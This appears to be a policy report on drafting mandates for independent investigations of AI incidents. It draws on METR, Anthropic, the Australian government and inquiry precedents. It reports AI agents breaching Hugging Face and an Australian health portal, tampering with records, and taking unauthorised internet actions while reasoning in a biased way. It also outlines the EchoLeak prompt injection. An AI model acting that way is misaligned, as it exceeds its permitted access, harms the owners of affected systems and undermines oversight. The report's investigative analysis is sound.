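Wijk and colleagues said, with good reason, that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and made nine researchers available during a very busy period, and the report came out four weeks after the agreement. Critics, including Redwood's own chief executive, said that the investigation may have missed the most important parts. Another critic praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. This critic wanted companies to give a neutral body the kind of access the NTSB has, by law if necessary.

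The critics are right about root causes, and OpenAI's own report strengthens their case, because it places the first warnings and the most suggestive fact about training outside the investigation's terms. The investigation still sets a good precedent for a first stage. METR had argued for quick, narrow first investigations as well as deep ones, and this one established facts about concealment and collaboration that readers would otherwise have had to accept on OpenAI's word. But the investigators' account of their scope includes no second stage and no outside body to take over the excluded subjects.

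METR and Redwood, which published on 26 August, had agreed not to ask whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. That omission soon looked like a mistake. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that OpenAI discovered the Australian incidents in August but did not tell the authorities until September, when it wrote to a general email address. Asking might not have revealed the Australian breaches any sooner, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to mention them to someone outside the company.

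### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's agreement is much less restrictive, at least in outline. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks and would have ended in November unless both sides extended it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but any extension still needs Anthropic's consent.

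The outline describes METR's task only as an independent investigation of the incidents. METR can therefore follow the evidence into training or management, which the seven questions at OpenAI did not allow, but readers will find it harder to tell whether the report answers everything it should. A short public list of questions, with permission to go beyond it, would have kept that freedom and let readers check the report for gaps.

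Other parts of the scope are uncertain. The outline mentions transcripts and staff, but not whether METR may run the models or search the training data. One outside company built all four test environments, where a set-up mistake left the models connected to the internet although their instructions said they had no access. Anthropic can open its own records to METR, but an agreement between the two can't oblige the outside company to answer questions.

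On 4 August the British AI Security Institute reported a fifth incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an in-depth analysis of this incident and the three that Anthropic had disclosed by then, and a plan for an independent review by METR. The signed agreement covers only the four incidents in the misconfigured tests, and Anthropic intends to assess the institute's transcripts separately. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what happened there. Leaving this incident out is a pity, because comparing it with the other four would help to separate faults in the test from faults in the model.

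The agreement helped uncover another incident before METR had found anything. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had turned up three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, staff realised that the search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Those tests included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. One example doesn't prove much, but a company has more reason to check its own work when it knows an outsider will soon see it.

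### Anthropic's own search for a cause

Anthropic published its own findings with the news of the agreement, and in them it substantially corrected its earlier account. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. After a longer look, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

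The change came partly from experiments that METR's agreement with OpenAI would not have allowed. Anthropic's researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the original transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real systems.

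Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training, going back to the Claude 4 series, but found no single root cause. It found examples during reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, but they did not become more common as training went on. More training aimed at good behaviour made the bias less common in tests.

Wide terms of reference don't guarantee that investigators will find a cause. Anthropic had all the access that METR asks for, no exclusions imposed by others, and a strong commercial reason to find the answer, but it still produced only a hypothesis. A mandate that requires investigators to state *the* root cause of a model's behaviour may therefore require something nobody can yet supply. It would be more realistic to require them to list the candidate causes, say how they tested each one, and give the evidence for and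 against it. Outsiders should be able to repeat the tests, since a company that has just built new models has an interest in finding that the problem is fading.

### Australia's review of its own readiness

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet issued the Australian terms and led the review. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the objective was to determine whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing arrangements were adequate to prepare for and respond to a cyber incident involving AI. The review would lead to recommendations on five subjects:

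- when and how companies and agencies must report AI-driven cyber incidents and related safety incidents;
- which parts of government are responsible, and when they should escalate an incident;
- what AI companies must disclose, and how they should cooperate during an incident;
- whether current offences, penalties and enforcement are enough to deter such incidents;
- how to strengthen the government's own networks.

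The model's behaviour appears only in the section headed "Context", which mentions "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". As in Sir Alan Budd's visa inquiry, the drafters left a concern in the background, and none of the five subjects required the reviewers to find out why the model acted as it did or whether OpenAI could have prevented it.

The terms come a little closer to covering OpenAI's conduct, since a review of notification rules could hardly ignore a company that had waited weeks to notify anyone. But they focus on what companies should have to do in future. They include no questions about what OpenAI knew in August, who decided to wait, or what safeguards were running in June, and they give the reviewers no stated power to get the company's records.

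The government was also reviewing itself. Services Australia collaborated on the review, although it runs the portal that the agents had accessed for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agency's staff know its systems best, so involving them makes sense for a quick technical exercise, but it is a poor way to find out whether the agency should have noticed the access in June, instead of learning about it from OpenAI in September.

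On 10 November, less than seven weeks after issuing the terms, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government did not release the findings or the report. The recommendations include considering compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents and exploring protections for developers that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

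Another recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct. The offence would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The June incident would have been an ideal test of what counts as reasonable, but the government has published no finding about the steps OpenAI took. Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws. Ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" but did not publish the evidence the review had gathered.

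Some of the questions the mandates left out went to Parliament instead. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a joint select committee on AI in October and described new internal safeguards. A committee can publicly press a company's executives for answers, but it is much less suited to reading thousands of transcripts. A description of new safeguards also doesn't establish why the old ones failed.

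The Australian terms improve on the two company agreements by covering the law, the regulators and the public bodies that the incident affected. METR could not examine any of these under an agreement with a developer. A government that wanted to establish the whole chain of causes could have kept these terms and added a technical investigation of the June incident, with a right to see OpenAI's logs. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which was already taking part, might have run it.

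### The mandates against METR's list

The table below compares the published work with METR's questions. The middle column covers Anthropic's own assessment, which METR's investigation may confirm or correct.

| METR's question | Hugging Face breach (METR and Redwood) | Claude incidents (Anthropic) | Australian incident (government) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models, in what conditions? | In scope | Answered: four models in seven test runs | Background only |
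| How did the reasoning develop? | In scope | Answered, with three incidents studied in depth | Not in the terms |
| Was there deception or collusion? | In scope | Found no concealment of evidence and no coordination | Not in the terms |
| Which safeguards were running? | Effectiveness excluded | Tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards | Not in the terms |
| Would the agents have gone further? | Excluded | Partly tested by re-running altered scenarios | Not in the terms |
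| Did training cause it? | Excluded | Investigated, with no single cause found | Not in the terms |
| Would the planned fixes work? | Excluded | Tested on newer models and monitors, with mixed results | Covers only government systems and the law |

Independent investigators have covered the top three rows for the Hugging Face breach. The remaining rows matter most for preventing a recurrence, and Anthropic has given the fullest answers to them, about its own models. Those answers cover more than OpenAI let outsiders look into, but no outsider has publicly confirmed them. If METR's work at Anthropic includes running the models and examining the training data, it will be a better precedent than the six days at OpenAI.

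Staff decisions don't appear in the table because METR's list barely covers them. In the Hugging Face case they may be the easiest cause to fix, because a company can change the rule about when an on-call engineer must stop a test far more quickly than it can retrain a model. Answering an eighth question, about who saw the warnings between May and July and why the tests continued, would have taken a few interviews and some internal messages. California's lawsuit is now the most likely way for anyone outside OpenAI to get an answer.

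## Writing the clauses on access, independence and follow-up

Adding a question about why OpenAI's test continued on 27 June would achieve little unless investigators also had a right to the interviews and messages that could answer it. A drafter should therefore write the questions and the access clauses together, and check that investigators have a way to answer each question.

### Matching questions to evidence

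*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors are conditions the agent met in use, such as an unclear request or a web page containing hidden commands. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding something, making a poor choice, or carrying out a good plan badly.

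They then work out which evidence could reveal which causes. The reasoning that a model writes out before acting can help with all three groups. A user's prompts help only with contextual factors, and the developer's records of changes to the system help only with system factors. An investigator who has only the conversation could therefore miss that a recent update caused the problem.

Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a real request, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two faults probably need different fixes. To determine which one occurred,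 investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the documents describing Copilot's defences.

The table below applies this approach to questions that an AI mandate is likely to include. The last row is an addition, because Ezell and colleagues do not list interviews or internal messages as evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
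| What did the agent do, and in what order? | Complete logs of inputs, outputs and tool use, with times | The developer, the business using the agent, and the owner of any system it entered |
| Did something it read mislead it? | The web pages, emails and tool responses as they were at the time | The business using the agent, and outside websites |
| Why did it act as it did? | Its written reasoning, and a chance to re-run it from the same point | The developer |
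| Would it have done something worse? | The same version of the model, with its surrounding software and settings | The developer |
| Did training or an update cause the behaviour? | Change logs, training data and earlier versions of the model | The developer |
| Why did people approve the system or ignore a warning? | Interviews, messages, alerts and approval records | The developer, the business using the agent, and any regulator |

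Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning, though tempting to treat as a confession, does not always match how the model reached its answer. The mandate should therefore let investigators test an explanation by re-running the agent under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.

If no clause would let investigators get the evidence needed to answer a question, the drafter can add such a clause, drop the question, or keep it and state that investigators may be unable to answer it. Keeping the question without that statement is the worst choice, because the report will still have to address it and will probably rely on the company's own account.

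### Preserving the evidence

AI logs can disappear quickly without anyone meaning to hide them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have no data stored. OpenAI took more than a month to notice the Australian breaches, and Anthropic took more than a month to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If those agents' logs had been kept for only 30 days, they would have been deleted before anyone looked for them.

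Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a default period, extend it if an investigation becomes necessary, and keep logs for longer where an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. These requirements have to be in a law, a licence or a standing agreement, because the terms of reference for a particular incident come too late.

A preservation clause should apply from when the company first learns of an incident until the investigators release it from the duty in writing. It should require the company to stop automatic deletion and keep the model, the software around it, the settings, the monitoring alerts and the staff's messages. The settings are easy to forget, but a model's output is partly random, so investigators may need the original random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, to reproduce what the model did.

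The clause should also require the company to keep the model in a form that investigators can run. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. That was a sensible precaution against another attack, but it meant METR and Redwood could not test the model.

Agents can also tamper with the records, as they did in that breach. METR argued in an October 2026 post, listed in its *Updates*, that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. In practice, this would mean immediately copying logs to a system that the agents can't write to. Keeping the logs for a long time puts privacy at risk, because they may contain the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the incident. A fair compromise would be to seal the full copy, let investigators open only what they need, and set a date for destroying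 the rest.

### Compelling the evidence

Traditional powers to compel evidence cover documents and witnesses. A court could order a company to hand over a model's weights, but investigators could do little with them without hardware to run the model and engineers who understood it. Investigators therefore need the power to make the company run the model on their instructions and explain the results. The power should also extend to contractors and cloud providers, since the developer may not hold all the logs.

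England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients, combines strong powers with strong protection for witnesses. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, its investigators can enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions, and intentionally obstructing them is an offence. In return, the Act generally prohibits HSSIB from disclosing the material it gathers, including what witnesses tell it. If someone asks the High Court to order its release, the court must weigh the interests of justice against the risk of discouraging future witnesses.

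This arrangement would suit AI incidents. An engineer could not refuse to explain why she had switched off a monitor, but neither her manager nor a prosecutor would normally see her answer. National powers rarely work well abroad, however. A government whose websites were attacked by a foreign company's AI agents may have no practical way to make that company's staff answer questions, although it could require cooperation from companies that sell to the public sector.

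### What remains possible when access is voluntary

Most outside investigators of AI companies have no power to compel anything, and AI safety institutes also rely largely on cooperation. They have the most bargaining power before they sign, because a company that has announced an independent investigation will find it awkward to admit that the investigators walked out over access. An investigator can use that power to insist on a clause that lets it publish a list of what it asked for and what the company refused.

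People and organizations outside the developer may hold some of the evidence. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face found in a forensic analysis that OpenAI's agents had carried out about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Investigators could use records like these from a victim to check whether a developer's logs were complete. Former employees and suppliers may also help, though a confidentiality agreement might prevent a former employee from doing so unless the company waives it.

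The US Cyber Safety Review Board shows that an investigative body can do useful work without the power to subpoena evidence. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021 to review major cyber incidents, and its members came from government and industry. Its best-known review examined how Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023. Microsoft cooperated, and the Board concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The Board also found that Microsoft had published an inaccurate explanation of the likely root cause. Microsoft admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct its public post until the following March, after repeated questions from the Board.

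Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, because the hackers had read the emails of senior US officials and the government was a major customer. A smaller AI developer with no public contracts might have declined. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to make the Board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not do so.

### Independence clause by clause

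An investigator can be independent in some respects but not others. Several people may control different parts of the work, and a company that gives up one kind of control can keep another.

| What someone controls | A weak term | A stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company picks the investigators. | An outside body picks them, and they declare their ties to the company. |
| Money | The company pays in stages. | Someone else pays, or the company puts the full sum in a separate account at the start. |
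| Dates | Any extension needs the company's consent. | The investigators can extend once if they publish their reasons. |
| Redaction | The company may remove anything that is not public. | The company may remove only listed kinds of material, with a reason each time. |
| Publication | The company approves the report. | The investigators publish on a set date, with or without the company's comments. |
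| Dismissal | The commissioner can end the work at will. | The commissioner can dismiss investigators only for stated misconduct, and a successor gets the evidence. |

METR is largely independent financially. It says it depends on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, but it accepts large amounts of free computing from the companies. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, so no developer could threaten it with bankruptcy, though one could still refuse it access.

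Appointing independent investigators is harder. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR would probably have to stand aside if it had to meet the independence rules for financial auditors. He may be right, but those rules work because there are many accountants. So few people can investigate a frontier model that a strict ban on social ties might leave nobody competent to do it. Adding a couple of outsiders to the team, such as an accident investigator and a security engineer from another industry, seems more practical.

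Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Banks can't remove the supervisors whom regulators place inside them, so this is a weak point in the comparison that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made between those supervisors and embedded evaluators.

### Dismissal by governments

A government appointment doesn't guarantee protection from dismissal either. The order that created the Cyber Safety Review Board required it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies broke into US agencies' systems through a software update. The Board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and never reviewed SolarWinds. The Log4j flaw was urgent, and others had already studied SolarWinds. But the change shows that naming the first subject in a founding document does little good if the officials in charge can replace it.

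In January 2025, at the start of the Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including everyone on the Board. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American telephone companies, and never finished the review. The department had not appointed new members by the end of 2025. It could stop the Board's work without abolishing the Board because an executive order had created the Board and the department controlled its membership.

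A statute gives more protection, but it may not prevent a dismissal. By law, the president can remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, without publicly giving any of these reasons, and Brown sued.

Governments can also absorb an investigator into another body. In July 2025 a review by Penny Dash, a doctor and health service chair, recommended moving HSSIB's functions into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals and can prosecute them. The government accepted the recommendation. HSSIB was still operating under its own name in September 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* that it had recently begun investigating hospitals' use of ambient voice technology, AI software that listens to consultations and drafts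 the notes.

A merger could save money and stop hospitals receiving conflicting advice from two bodies. But a nurse may speak less freely to someone who works for the regulator, even if the law still protects what she says. American pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to their regulator for much the same reason. If the merger goes ahead, the investigators will need their own records system that inspectors can't open, and a head whom the regulator's chief executive can't overrule.

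### How METR's terms changed during 2026

METR's disclosures about its agreements show how much the terms can vary, even with the same company. For the Frontier Risk Report in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

A review published on 20 October had much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but it can't show how vetoes work in general, because a vetoed review would not have been published. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from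 Anthropic's internal risk report, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

They had agreed to those terms before Anthropic changed its approach. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

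METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, showed the effect of that remaining power. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secret information.

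When investigators have a right to disclose redactions, readers can see that something is missing and roughly how much, but they still have to trust the investigators about what it was. That is much better than a veto. The right also left METR free to criticise the company. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a figure just below two and described a higher one as plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

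METR had been critical under earlier terms too. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research, although METR agreed with the claim based on other evidence. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published its review of the original alongside an updated review. Drafters should copy this practice, since otherwise a company could fix its errors after an outsider found them and publish only the favourable second review.

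Given these criticisms, Gyges's claim that METR can't be a meaningful check seems too strong. But he is right that METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, so the arrangement won't be fully tested until METR wants to publish something very damaging to the company.

### The developer's case for confidentiality

Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work, such as details of computing and training, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing a method that speeds it up could do more harm than leaving out evidence. But the redactions also protect the company's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

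Every extra person with access also adds some risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. Attackers also probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. In an account of its safeguards, METR (2026) explains that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codename.

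Companies can reduce the risk by having investigators work on company computers in company offices, as Anthropic does with METR. However, the company may then be able to see which files the investigators open and what they write. The mandate should prohibit the company from monitoring the investigators' notes and searches except to detect a leak, and should let the investigators discuss their findings away from the company's offices and computers.

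In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other scientists can then form their own view and judge the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She adds that companies mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents, because sharing it privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. She accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete transparency impossible. For example, METR and Redwood did not publish the prompts they used in the Hugging Face investigation.

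Companies have a strong case for keeping model weights, unfixed security flaws, personal data and details of training methods confidential, but a much weaker one for the date on which a manager saw a warning. Confidentiality is also mainly a reason to limit what is published, and gives a company little reason to keep a subject out of the investigation. OpenAI could have let METR and Redwood examine its safeguards and then redacted the details that would help an attacker.

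A good redaction clause would list the permitted grounds, explicitly exclude embarrassment, and require a reason for each removal. If the two sides disagree, someone with access to the full text, such as a retired judge advised by an engineer, could decide within a week or two. Redactions should also expire, because a training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. The company should then have to restore the passage or give a new reason for keeping it out.

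### Duties to answer recommendations

A report that nobody has to answer is easy to ignore. Sir Brian Langstaff kept the Infected Blood Inquiry open for this reason, but requiring a reply costs less. In the United States, the transportation secretary has 90 days to respond formally to an NTSB recommendation, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, with a timetable or reasons for refusing. In England, organisations must reply in writing to HSSIB's recommendations by a deadline it sets, and people who receive a coroner's report on preventing future deaths have 56 days to respond.

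These duties make a refusal public and give the investigators something specific to criticise. They don't force anyone to agree, but publicity and criticism may be enough if legislators and the press are paying attention.

A good recent example is the NTSB's investigation of the midair collision between an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. The Board investigated for a year, published more than 19,000 pages of evidence, and issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

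One recommendation was for aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's position signals and can warn the crew. Since 2020, regulators had required most aircraft there to transmit these signals but not to receive them. In the Board's simulation, the system alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again 35 seconds before it.

In response, members of the House of Representatives introduced the ALERT Act. On 26 February 2026 the Board told them that it could not support the bill. The Board objected that the bill would address only a few of its recommendations and would not require ADS-B In, and published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The committees then met the Board over several weeks and revised the text. In *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (NTSB, 2026), the Board said that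 the 24 March version would require actions that, when completed, would address its recommendations. The House and Senate still had to reconcile competing bills.

The Board's letter was probably not the only reason for the change, since the victims' families and several senators were also pressing for a stronger law. But the Board could object so precisely because its recommendations were specific. If it had advised regulators to "improve awareness of nearby aircraft", the first version of the bill would arguably have met that recommendation.

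The case also shows that a duty to reply can achieve little by itself. The Board had recommended ADS-B In long before the collision, and regulators had still not required it. The 90-day rule applies only to the transportation secretary, although the Board also wanted the Pentagon to equip military aircraft. An AI mandate should impose the duty to reply on everyone likely to receive a recommendation, including the developer, its suppliers, the businesses using the model and the regulator. A contract can bind only the parties that sign it, so binding the others would take a statute or a separate promise from each.

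Ninety days may be too long to wait for a developer's reply when the company could release another model in that time. A developer could reasonably have 14 days to reply to recommendations about an agent that is still running, and 90 days for those about changes to training or management. Each recommendation should specify who must act and how an outsider could check that they did it. "Strengthen monitoring" is too vague to check, but an investigator could check "stop any test within an hour if an agent reaches the internet without permission" by staging such an escape and timing the response. The mandate should fund the investigators to return after about six months and run this check.

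## Amending the terms after work has begun

Investigators often discover within weeks that their terms leave out something that matters. They or their commissioner can respond in four ways.

The quickest way to amend the terms is for the investigators to reinterpret them. This works when the existing wording already covers the new question and investigators need no extra powers to pursue it. If the terms ask how an agent got past "the company's controls", investigators could reasonably decide that the controls include the staff who were supposed to watch the agent. They should publish their interpretation early, as Lord Justice Salmon advised.

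The commissioner should amend the mandate when its wording rules the question out and the same investigators could answer it with their existing powers. If the question is already in scope but witnesses refuse to answer it, new wording won't help, and the commissioner should convert the investigation into one with stronger powers. A new mandate is better when the question needs different people, or when the first report is nearly finished and an amendment would delay it. At Mid Staffordshire, for example, the findings on the hospital came out years before those on its regulators.

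### The British rules

Section 5 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* lets a minister amend an inquiry's terms at any time if the minister considers that the public interest requires it. The minister must consult the chair first but doesn't need the chair's agreement, and must then tell Parliament the new terms.

The minister can also suspend an inquiry under section 13, but only to let another investigation finish or to let a court or tribunal decide a related case. The suspension can last until a set date, until a set event, or until the minister gives notice, and the panel cannot use its powers in the meantime. If a victim sued an AI developer two months into an inquiry, the minister could suspend the inquiry until the case ended, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Section 14 lets the minister end an inquiry early and does not limit the grounds for doing so.

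A minister who suspends or ends an inquiry must consult the chair and put written reasons before Parliament. The Act does not require reasons for amending the terms, so ministers who wanted to protect a government department could remove it from the terms without explaining why. A minister also needs the chair's consent to enlarge the panel beyond the number originally proposed, but could delete half the terms after only consulting the chair.

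### Prosecutions at the Post Office

The inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon software needed a change of legal status as well as amended terms. It had no legal powers when Scully (2020), the minister responsible, announced its original terms in September 2020, and it relied on promises of cooperation from the Post Office and Fujitsu, the software's supplier. Ministers made it a statutory inquiry on 1 June 2021, and its amended terms took effect the same day.

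| Subject | Terms of September 2020 | Terms of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions | Excluded the Post Office's "prosecution function" and "matters of criminal law" | Dropped both exclusions and added the "use of information from Horizon when taking action against persons" accused over missing money |
| Management | Controls "now in place" | "Historic and current" controls, and any failings in them |
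| Sources of evidence | The Post Office, Fujitsu and the business department | The same three, and UK Government Investments, which manages the state's stake in the Post Office |
| Settlement with postmasters | Excluded | Excluded, though the inquiry could examine the events leading to it |

The government's reasons for the original exclusions were weak. A minister told the House of Lords in October 2020 that the Post Office was not conducting any private prosecutions and had no plans to (Parallel Parliament, 2020), but the postmasters were asking about past prosecutions. He also argued that only the courts could decide criminal matters. That was a better point, because postmasters were then appealing against their convictions, but it justified only a temporary exclusion. The drafters could have written terms that brought prosecutions into scope once the appeal court had ruled.

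Postmasters pressed for changes to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry before its chair did. Alan Bates, who founded their campaign group, threatened to take the government to court after it refused in March 2021 to pause the inquiry, make it statutory and consult on its terms, according to The Consultation Institute's *Post office counters injustice inquiry prompts claim for consultation*. In April the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. The chair, Sir Wyn Williams, then asked for the inquiry to be made statutory and suggested amendments to its terms. He explained in the inquiry's *Statement from the Chair, 19 May 2021* (2021) that the judgment had opened up important lines of enquiry, some of them previously undisclosed.

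Williams also wrote that he had always considered the decisions behind the prosecutions to be within his terms, despite the exclusion, but he accepted that other people read the terms differently. This disagreement did little harm while everyone was cooperating voluntarily. It became more serious after the conversion, because he could then compel evidence, and a witness's lawyer could have argued that a demand for prosecution files went beyond the terms. A commissioner who converts an investigation should therefore clear up any doubtful wording at the same time.

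Ministers originally chose an inquiry without statutory powers so that Williams could work quickly, according to the UK government's *Government strengthens Post Office Horizon IT inquiry with statutory powers*. Converting it to a statutory inquiry moved the reporting date from summer 2021 to autumn 2022, a date the inquiry later abandoned because of the volume of documents. The inquiry also postponed public hearings from June 2021 to early 2022. It said in its *Statement of Approach 004* that it would build on the work already done.

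The new terms helped later in 2021, when Williams asked organisations to waive legal privilege, which normally keeps a lawyer's advice to a client secret, over material relevant to those terms. Computer Weekly's *Post Office agrees to share privileged legal information with Horizon scandal inquiry* points out how important this was for the advice the Post Office had received during prosecutions. The Post Office would have had an easy reason to refuse under terms that excluded the prosecution function.

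### Deaths in Essex mental health units

The inquiry that became the Lampard Inquiry started in January 2021, also without legal powers. Its first chair, the psychiatrist Geraldine Strathdee, was investigating the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex between 2000 and 2020. Her terms already covered the deaths that needed investigating, but she couldn't get enough evidence from staff.

Strathdee (2023) reported in *Open letter from Dr Geraldine Strathdee* that the inquiry had written to more than 14,000 current and former staff, and that 11 had agreed to attend an evidence session. The main hospital trust had told her only a month earlier that the number of deaths was close to 2,000, up from 1,500. The health secretary, Steve Barclay, asked whether she could do more to encourage staff. More came forward, but three-quarters were senior managers. That April, Strathdee (2023) told Barclay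 in *Update on the Inquiry’s work and letter from the Chair* that fewer than 30% of the named staff involved in the deaths under investigation had agreed to attend. She asked for a statutory inquiry.

These figures are a good model for a conversion request because they showed which witnesses were missing and that persuasion had failed. An AI investigator could likewise report how many of the engineers who handled an alert agreed to an interview. The total number of interviews would be less informative, because a company can offer many interviews with managers who saw nothing relevant.

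The government took more than nine months after announcing the conversion to publish the final terms. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Non-statutory phase of the Inquiry*, Barclay announced the conversion in June 2023, Strathdee resigned, and the conversion took formal effect in October under Baroness Lampard. Lampard consulted the public in November and sent her proposed terms to the health secretary in mid-December. In March, Lampard (2024) complained in *Update from the Chair on the Terms of Reference* that she still had no final terms and could not begin the substantive work. The government published them on 10 April. The public consultation had taken only four weeks, while ministers took nearly four months to approve the text.

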